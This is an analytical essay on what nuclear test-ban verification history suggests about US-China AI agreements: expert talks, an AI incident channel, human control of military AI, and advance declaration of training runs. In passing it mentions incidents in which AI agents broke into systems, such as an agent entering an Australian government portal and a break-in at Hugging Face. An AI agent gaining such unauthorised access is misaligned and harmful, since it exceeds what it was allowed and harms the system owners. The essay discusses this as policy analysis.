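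If one racer is enough to cause the danger, a government does best to limit AI when its rival does (a payoff of 3 against 2) but to race when its rival races (−2 against −3). Shared fear can therefore give governments a motive to sign that they lacked before. This motive is more direct than the one in 1963, because the Cuban crisis had made leaders afraid of war, not of testing. But each government would act on it only if it believed the other was holding back. In 1963, American aircraft could collect evidence of this over the oceans, whereas an AI agreement would need access to chips and data centres.

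If the danger arises only when both sides race, each government wants the other to be the one that stops. The more frightened side gives way and the bolder one gets the lead, so each benefits from looking unafraid. This makes public confidence like Trump's hard to interpret, because a president who privately feared losing control of AI would also have a reason to sound confident.

The reply also depends on both governments believing in the danger. Officials who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology would fall in the second column, where limits seem to help the rival. People who expect superintelligence have the strongest reason to fear it, but also the strongest reason to think that getting there first would be decisive. Xi's call for human control and Bessent's talk of shared risks suggest some common concern, but neither man has yet said that it justifies giving up a model.

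## What can expert talks achieve before governments are ready to negotiate?

Expert talks can design and try out a monitoring system and train the people who will run it, so that governments can write a treaty quickly once they want one. There is little evidence from the nuclear case after 1963 that such work makes governments want a treaty. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor an underground test ban to the standard Washington had asked for in 1963, but governments did not adopt a full ban until 1996, and it is still not in force.

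### The Group of Scientific Experts

After 1963 the disarmament conference in Geneva kept inviting seismologists to occasional meetings, but the science advanced elsewhere. In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a study by seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers. They judged that explosions of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, and those between 1 and 10 kilotons were detectable in most regions. Smaller ones were hard to detect, especially if the tester muffled them in a cavity. The seismologists thought that 50 to 100 good stations would be enough, compared with the roughly 170 control posts proposed in 1958.

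*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) is an insider's account of what followed, by an Italian seismologist who attended the conference's last occasional meeting in July 1973. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left it convinced that such meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a fixed agenda and a clear mandate from political authorities. On 22 July 1976 the conference agreed to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva for the next twenty years. Governments on both sides of the Cold War sent scientists. A report to the Conference on Disarmament, as the conference was later called, lists contributions from experts of 32 countries by about 1991, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and Iran.

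The conference asked the Group to specify a network of stations, a way to send their data quickly, and centres to analyse it. None of these tasks required the scientists to decide whether the system would be good enough for a treaty, the question on which every expert had backed his own government in 1959.

The Group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as when it arrived and how strong it was. A station might record ten or more signals a day, and in the 1970s its staff read the values off paper and sent them by telex. Level II was the recording itself, which took up far more space, so stations would send it only on request, for events that looked interesting. Three large trials tested the scheme:

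- 1984: Stations in 37 countries sent Level I reports over the circuits that weather services use, as Romney, Huszar and colleagues, in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, recorded. (Carl Romney was the seismologist whose earthquake estimates had misled Congress.)
- 1991: Stations sent full recordings as well, by satellite, at 3.1 megabytes a day. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them.
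- 1995 to 2000: A single prototype centre in Arlington replaced the four. More than 50 countries took part, and over 200 facilities sent data, some of them listening for sound in the air and the ocean or sampling for radioactive particles. The centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events.

Most of the data in these trials came from natural earthquakes, so a government could rehearse monitoring a test ban for years without revealing anything about its weapons. It could also find out whether its rivals' stations worked and whether their staff reported honestly.

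### Instruments beside the test sites

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, put seismometers on Soviet soil, which neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy had managed to do. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May, and by July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres of the main Soviet test site. The agreement also provided for stations around the American test site in Nevada.

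The monitoring project in Kazakhstan was politically possible because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted Washington to join the testing halt that the Soviet Union had begun on its own in August 1985. The United States kept testing, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987. The Americans then had to switch off their instruments during Soviet tests, so their stations never recorded a Soviet nuclear explosion at close range. They did record earthquakes and, that September, chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons. The recordings showed that the hard rock of Kazakhstan carries weak signals a long way, so a small secret test there would be harder to hide than data from Nevada suggested. The project also undercut the argument that Moscow would never admit foreign monitors.

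The governments ran the next experiments themselves. To help settle their dispute over the 150-kiloton limit of 1974, they agreed in 1988 that each would measure one of the other's explosions. In these Joint Verification Experiments, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans favoured lowering a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the energy of the explosion. The Soviets preferred to work from seismic waves, as outside observers already did. Using both methods on the same explosions let each side see how well the two methods agreed.

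The experiments helped the two governments write the new measuring rules of 1990 that allowed them to ratify the 150-kiloton limit. That was a modest result for so much cooperation, because both countries had at least roughly observed the limit since the 1970s.

### The treaty of 1996

No advance in seismology prompted the main steps toward a full test ban in the 1990s. The Soviet Union announced a new halt to testing in 1991, and Congress imposed one on the United States in 1992. Negotiations on a full ban opened at the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended. In 1995 the countries without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers accepted 1996 as the date for finishing a test ban.

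The diplomats could draw on the Group's work once they began negotiating. Its plan for the third trial had 58 primary seismic stations and 93 auxiliary ones, and the treaty has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary. The treaty adds 60 stations that detect sound in the air, 80 that sample for radioactive material and 11 that monitor the oceans. Even so, monitoring underground tests was the most controversial part of verifying the treaty, according to NSF (1996), the American science agency that helped pay for the seismic network. India blocked the finished text in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

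The diplomats also settled who could order an inspection, a question their predecessors had failed to resolve. Any party may request one, and it goes ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council vote for it. No country has a veto. The Group had not worked on voting rules.

By September 2026 the treaty had 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. It enters into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not:

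- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified the treaty and then revoked its ratification in 2023.

In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny. Still, fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 took place in the past three decades.

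The monitoring system already works, although the treaty has not entered into force. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs it with software from the prototype centre in Arlington and, Console writes, help from many of the Group's former members. In 2006 the system detected North Korea's first test, a blast of less than 1 kiloton. Only the inspections have to wait until the treaty is in force.

*We Need AI Treaties*, by the Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, argues that the biggest obstacle to agreement on nuclear red lines was that adversaries could not check each other's promises, and that agreement had to wait until engineers had built the means to do so. This may be true of some treaties, such as those that required inspectors to count warheads. The test ban is a poor example because the tools came decades before the 1996 treaty. Richards and Zavales find that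 the network proposed in 1958, which was never built, would have performed about ten times better than Washington demanded in 1963. Better instruments had reduced the yield in dispute by 1999, but when the US Senate rejected the treaty that year by 51 votes to 48, some opponents still argued that small tests could escape detection.

### Today's AI talks beside those of 1958

At least four kinds of expert talks on AI are under way. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since October 2023. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. Government AI institutes, which test models for their own countries, formed a network in November 2024. Several American and Chinese institutions also hold unofficial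 dialogues. The longest-running one on AI and security is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University.

| Talks | Who picks the participants | Question | Data shared | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Governments | Can a test ban be monitored? | Records of nuclear tests | Three governments, which opened treaty talks ten weeks later |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | Governments | How should a global seismic network work? | Recordings, mostly of earthquakes | The disarmament conference received the reports but had no duty to act |
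| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers | Which dangers and limits can scientists agree on? | None beyond published work | Nobody |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks the writers, governments name advisers | What does the evidence show? | Published research | Governments receive it but have no duty to act |
| Network of government AI institutes | Governments | How should testers measure models? | Test methods and results | Each institute's own government, if it chooses |
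| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | The two institutions | How can the two countries avoid a military crisis caused by AI? | Definitions and proposals | Nobody |

The network comes closest to the 1958 Conference of Experts in who attends, since its members are public bodies. Its founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them, so the network resembles that conference with only the Western team present. When American and Chinese experts do meet, a host has usually invited them as individuals. The AI Safety Report is a partial exception. It came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Stephen Clare, one of its lead authors, describes it as an evidence base modelled on the UN's climate reports and backed by more than 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies, according to Digital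 Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). China had a member on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition.

The questions are also much wider than in 1958. Fisk and Fedorov had to say whether particular instruments could detect a nuclear test. The AI Safety Report covers everything from job losses to bioweapons and makes no policy recommendations. The scientists of the International Dialogues want better verification methods but do not build or test any. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue takes up a narrower question, but its participants lack data like the earthquake counts that the seismologists had. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays by members of both delegations, Sisson points out that there is no accepted way to estimate the likelihood of any type of AI-caused military crisis. She suggests ranking the dangers by how many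 scenarios could lead to each one, or by how soon the technology will be ready for military use, and admits that she has no reason to prefer either method.

None of the AI groups shares data as revealing as the test records of 1958. The institutes in the network have come nearest to the seismologists' trials. In a first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, partly to see how differences in method changed the scores. Meta had already published the model, so, like an earthquake, it was something real that they could all measure without revealing a secret. The Brookings-Tsinghua group is concerned with military systems. Colin Kahl, an American member and former defence official, suggests that the United States and China exchange their principles for testing AI but not the code. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese delegation,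 wants a detailed log that sorts AI failures by type and impact. If both armed forces kept such logs in a common format and exchanged even a harmless part of them, they would have something like the Group's Level I data.

The sharpest difference is whether governments have to respond to what the experts produce. Eisenhower answered the 1958 report within a day. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, says that governments have "total deniability" about what unofficial talks produce. He considers this an advantage because experts can explore where policies might overlap without committing anyone. He adds that governments can also walk away from official expert groups, citing a UN cybersecurity group he took part in.

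### What the US-China dialogue has proposed

Brookings and Tsinghua began their dialogue in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). That September, about two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Washington, two participants published proposals for the governments, which the Straits Times described in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The two participants start from a case in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves the other government minutes to decide whether it is under attack.

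Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, and wants energy, finance and healthcare protected. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Finally, he proposes a military hotline for AI incidents that would let one government tell the other that a strange operation was an accident or still under investigation.

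The hotline's weakness is that one side may refuse to answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. A more basic difference from the 1958 report is that they contain nothing an instrument could check. An outside observer cannot tell whether a human or a program launched a cyberattack. A 2015 agreement between the two countries had a similar problem. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that each promised not to steal the other's trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping its own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, so the promise did not last.

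The dialogue's most solid product is a pair of glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts, showing how each side defines its terms. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared in August 2024 and had gained ten more entries by January 2026. The work is slow, and after seven years Jiang was still asking for an agreed meaning of human control.

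It is hard to establish how far the dialogue has influenced governments. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on human control over nuclear decisions among the dialogue's achievements, and Biden and Xi adopted that principle in November 2024. But Brookings is judging its own project, and officials could have reached so modest a principle without help. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the dialogue for Brookings, calls those talks "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for. The Conference of Experts began with the same kind of misunderstanding, and five years of unofficial conversation before the 2024 talks did not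 prevent it from happening again.

Other channels work similarly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing that October. Former officials, academics and people from industry talked off the record about chips, AI and mobile networks, and produced recommendations.

### The case for starting early

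*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker's 2023 study, gives the fullest argument that technical work should come first. Baker examined whether the difficulties that nuclear negotiators met, such as secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents, would be worse for a treaty on large training runs. He concludes that with preparation each could be reduced to a level that states have already accepted in nuclear agreements. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so revealing the location of a data centre should be tolerable.

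He recommends that engineers develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips compute. Governments should then build a first verification system, even one with large gaps, whose rules let them close the gaps quickly "if and when the political will arises". All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered every declared nuclear site in a country. After Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, governments gave inspectors stronger powers to look for hidden sites. The superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

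Baker reports that the strongest system of each type has no known major failure. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he also finds only a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, and his list would omit any that went undetected. Engineers can make the first of his two preparations without a treaty, but the second requires governments that are already willing to accept some checking, so it cannot come before all political agreement. The seismic trials suggest a middle course, since the Group had a prototype monitoring system running before the negotiators had finished a treaty.

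Starting expert talks early also gives people negotiating experience. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, warn that when arms control stalls, countries lose people who know how to negotiate it. They say that a verification system needs technical experts to make it work and diplomats to make it acceptable. They responded with a three-day workshop for 25 officials and specialists from every region, which included a simulated negotiation. Fewer people know how to negotiate AI agreements, and hardly any have worked as both technical experts and diplomats.

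In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) make the same recommendation from a more sceptical view of history. The two nuclear specialists hold that the main obstacles to verification have been political, both at home and between states, and expect this to stay true for AI. They still advise AI researchers to prepare technical work now, even if a political opening looks unlikely, and to gather the technical advisers whom negotiators will need. They also propose an expert verification exchange. They think AI writers often confuse two kinds of checking. International inspectors look for civilian nuclear material that a state may be diverting to weapons, whereas in arms control two rivals check a limit that both have accepted. An expert group would have to know which of these it was designing for, because a system for supervising companies inside one country can rely on that country's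 police and courts.

### The case that talks buy delay

Israelsson and Dahlman's complaint in 1973 fits most AI talks today. The participants meet, agree on a text and go home, and nobody has to do anything before the next meeting. ChinaTalk notes how many unofficial talks took place in the two years when the governments held none. A government under pressure to limit AI can point to these talks as a reason to wait. Some experts would be content with talks that lead to no treaty. According to a PYMNTS summary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of Brookings recommend a technical exchange on reducing AI risks instead of an arms control negotiation, because they think regular contact is more realistic than formal agreements.

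The nuclear record partly supports the suspicion that governments use expert talks to delay negotiations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped negotiating a full test ban in 1980, and the Reagan administration decided in 1982 not to resume. The Group of Scientific Experts kept meeting throughout, and testing continued. But Washington said openly that it had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, so it did not need the Group as an excuse. The joint US-Soviet experiments of 1988 are a better example of delay, because they were part of the Reagan administration's plan to settle how to verify the old 150-kiloton limit before discussing anything lower.

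A government mandate does not guarantee useful results either. The scientists of 1959 had one but could not agree. In 1986, unofficial seismologists without a mandate from Washington got closer to the Soviet test site than any American official had. It seems to matter more whether a group has a task its members can carry out together without first deciding what their governments should accept. For AI, such a task could be the staged breaches that Baker and colleagues recommend, with American and Chinese engineers on opposite teams. They could use published models so that neither side risked revealing secrets. None of the talks in the table has taken on a task like this.

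The seismologists also had time that AI engineers may lack. Between 1976 and 1996 their equipment went from telex to satellite links, but the shaking from a 1-kiloton explosion in the same rock did not change, so they could keep building on their earlier measurements. A model of a given ability takes less compute to train every year, so a method designed to find today's training runs may miss those of five years from now.

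## Could governments begin with a limited AI agreement, as they did in 1963?

The United States and China have already made a start, though a smaller one than the 1963 treaty. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, according to Bessent, their presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The 1963 treaty required its signatories to stop tests they had been conducting, but neither of these arrangements requires anyone to stop building or training anything.

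### Does AI have an equivalent of the atmosphere?

One lesson people draw from 1963 is that rivals should agree first on limits that each can check from outside and leave the rest for later. Doing so in 1963 also removed most of the harm that had alarmed the public, because the explosions easiest to detect from abroad were the ones that caused the fallout.

Outsiders can observe some parts of AI too, such as released models, large data centres and some break-ins by AI agents. But a ban limited to what they can see would miss most of what worries people who want a treaty, above all the training of models that companies keep to themselves. Most of the limited agreements under discussion in 2026 would therefore have governments warn each other, keep humans in charge of certain decisions, or declare what their companies are training, rather than ban anything.

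### Warning each other of incidents

On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing had consistently pressed to reopen that issue.

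The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry published its own the next day. The table compares the American wording, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the ministry's wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
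|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
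| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the term "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept "AI" in its own text. The two governments agree about the channel itself, but neither has described it in more than a sentence or two.

Chinese officials count the September trade talks as the dialogue's first session. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue because they already lead the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. In November, Taiwan's *United Daily News* (2026) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November, again as part of the trade consultations. This arrangement puts senior officials who meet often in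 charge of the dialogue, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips, and the trade truce between the two countries expires in January 2027.

Before that session, nobody outside the two governments knew what would trigger a warning. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Three specialists gave VOA their expectations:

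- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants anything that touches nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

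The choice of trigger would make a large difference. The Australian government portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June belonged to neither country, so Triolo's trigger would not have covered that incident. The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, would probably have met Triolo's test but failed Chan's, because it did nothing comparable to shutting down a hospital.

Neither government could check that the other was reporting everything. If an agent from one country damages computers in the other, the victim may notice and ask why nobody reported it. An accident inside a company's own test systems leaves no trace abroad, and the company's government may not know about it either. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the work.

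Governments would sometimes want to report incidents even if nobody were checking. If an American company's agent attacked a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington would want Beijing to know at once that nobody had ordered it. But if the incident exposed a secret model, or a weakness a rival could exploit, Washington would have reason to stay silent. Triolo thinks the channel could help even when tensions are high, but that whether it survives depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

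Even a communication channel that worked perfectly would leave both countries free to train whatever AI systems they liked. It would be more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 than the test-ban treaty they signed that August.

### Keeping humans in military decisions

The White House's published account of Biden and Xi's November 2024 meeting in Lima includes their statement on human control of nuclear weapons decisions.

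Bessent described a wider understanding on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He said in an interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule would require a person to take part even when software picks a target for a single drone. Under the second alone, a government could let software run a whole swarm of drones once a general had approved the operation.

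Only the American side has described the agreement. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account of the talks, published by Xinhua, includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

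In the 2024 promise, each side agreed not to let software alone decide to launch nuclear weapons. Outsiders could not see a breach, so the strength of the promise depends on what a government would gain by breaking it. It would gain little, since a mistake by the software could destroy its own country. Each side can therefore keep the promise without trusting the other.

In ordinary combat, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A rule on human involvement would restrain both militaries most in fast combat, where each also has the strongest reason to break it.

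Liao proposes defining in advance which decisions must stay with humans. Without clear limits, he says, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also complains that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. The two armed forces could do some of this work without inspecting each other. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's September text includes a plan for them to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, though it does not link the memorandum to AI.

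Whatever the two armed forces wrote down, the understanding would leave out civilian AI and the training of more powerful models.

### Declaring large training runs in advance

Daley's scheme covers training, but it replaces a limit with a warning. He offers it as a test case for thinking about verification and not as a finished plan. It would work roughly as follows:

1. American and Chinese law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering.
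2. A developer would declare every training run above an agreed amount of compute before starting it.
3. A technical office under joint American and Chinese control would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and compare them with lists of chips.
4. If the evidence suggested a breach, the office would ask for limited access to the site.
5. An undeclared or unmonitored run above the threshold would be a breach. The two governments would have agreed beforehand on the consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

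A developer who followed these steps could train a model of any size. The rival government would know the training run was happening and have time to respond.

Daley thinks two rivals might accept this if both expect AI development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. If one of them believes a lead could be decisive, warning the other would weaken its own advantage, so the country in front has no reason to join. Bessent's public position in November was close to this. He told CNBC, "We must stay ahead," in the same interview in which he described the military understanding.

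Finding an undeclared run is no easier than finding a forbidden one, since the chips and buildings are the same. But governments would be less tempted to cheat, because hiding a run they could have declared would gain them only surprise. Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal gives a rough idea of the effect. The table halves the gain from cheating in the earlier example of a limit, varies what the two countries save by having a deal, and keeps the other values the same.

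| Deal | Gain from cheating | Joint saving | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 100 | 20 | 33% |
| Warning | 50 | 20 | 6% |
| Warning | 50 | 10 | 22% |
| Warning | 50 | 5 | 56% |

The last two rows matter because a deal that lets both countries keep racing saves them less money and removes less danger. In this example, a warning deal needs less monitoring than a limit only if the warning deal keeps more than about three-eighths of the original saving.

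Governments could use satellites to check part of a declaration without inspectors. Each government could list its data centres above about 10 MW, and the other could compare the list with its own images. This is the closest AI equivalent to a ban that governments can verify by national technical means, but the joint office would still need records from the data centres to check the runs themselves.

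Training runs would also have to be detected in time. Daley points out that a system that discovers a run after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. He wants records kept during training and a fast way to challenge a suspicious run. He also acknowledges that other countries host chips and would have to cooperate.

Better training methods would weaken a declaration threshold just as they weaken a limit. Governments might find a declaration threshold easier to lower than a limit, though, because newly covered developers would have to disclose their training runs but could still carry them out.

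### Two readings of 1963

Supporters of limited agreements can describe the 1963 treaty as a first step. Its preamble commits the parties to keep negotiating for an end to all nuclear tests, and Kennedy presented it to Americans as the start of a long process. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, the first US-Soviet agreements on long-range missiles in 1972, and the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests in 1974. On this account, each negotiation made the next one seem less strange to officials who were used to refusing.

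Critics can argue that the 1963 treaty removed the pressure for a full ban. Once testing moved underground, many people lost their reason to protest, and a full ban took another 33 years.

The critics explain what happened to testing better, although a full ban was not within reach in the summer of 1963. Their case is stronger for the late 1960s, when the seismology was good enough but governments lacked the will. Continued public worry about fallout in children's milk might have supplied some of that will. The supporters' case is more plausible for arms control in general, but the order of the treaties does not prove that one led to the next.

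An AI agreement would also lack the goal that the 1963 treaty stated in its preamble. In October 2026, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, however, Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

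The critics' reading mostly fits the incident channel. Break-ins by AI agents caused much of the alarm of 2026, and a government can present the channel as its answer even though warnings sent after break-ins do not prevent them. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. The channel is more likely to become the foundation Sisson describes if it leads both governments to require incident reports from their companies, because those rules would remain useful in a wider agreement.

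The understandings on human control are even more open to the critics' reading. Bessent's version covers only military decisions, although "human control" sounds like a promise about AI as a whole, and he said that it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. His version could become a first step if the two armed forces wrote down which decisions they meant.

Advance declaration of training runs is the best candidate for a real first step. It would create the chip inventories, records and joint office that a later limit would need, and governments could then turn the declaration threshold into a ceiling. However, it could calm the public too soon, since people may mistake a declared run for an approved one. The two governments have also shown less interest in it than in any other candidate, and neither of their September texts mentions training runs.
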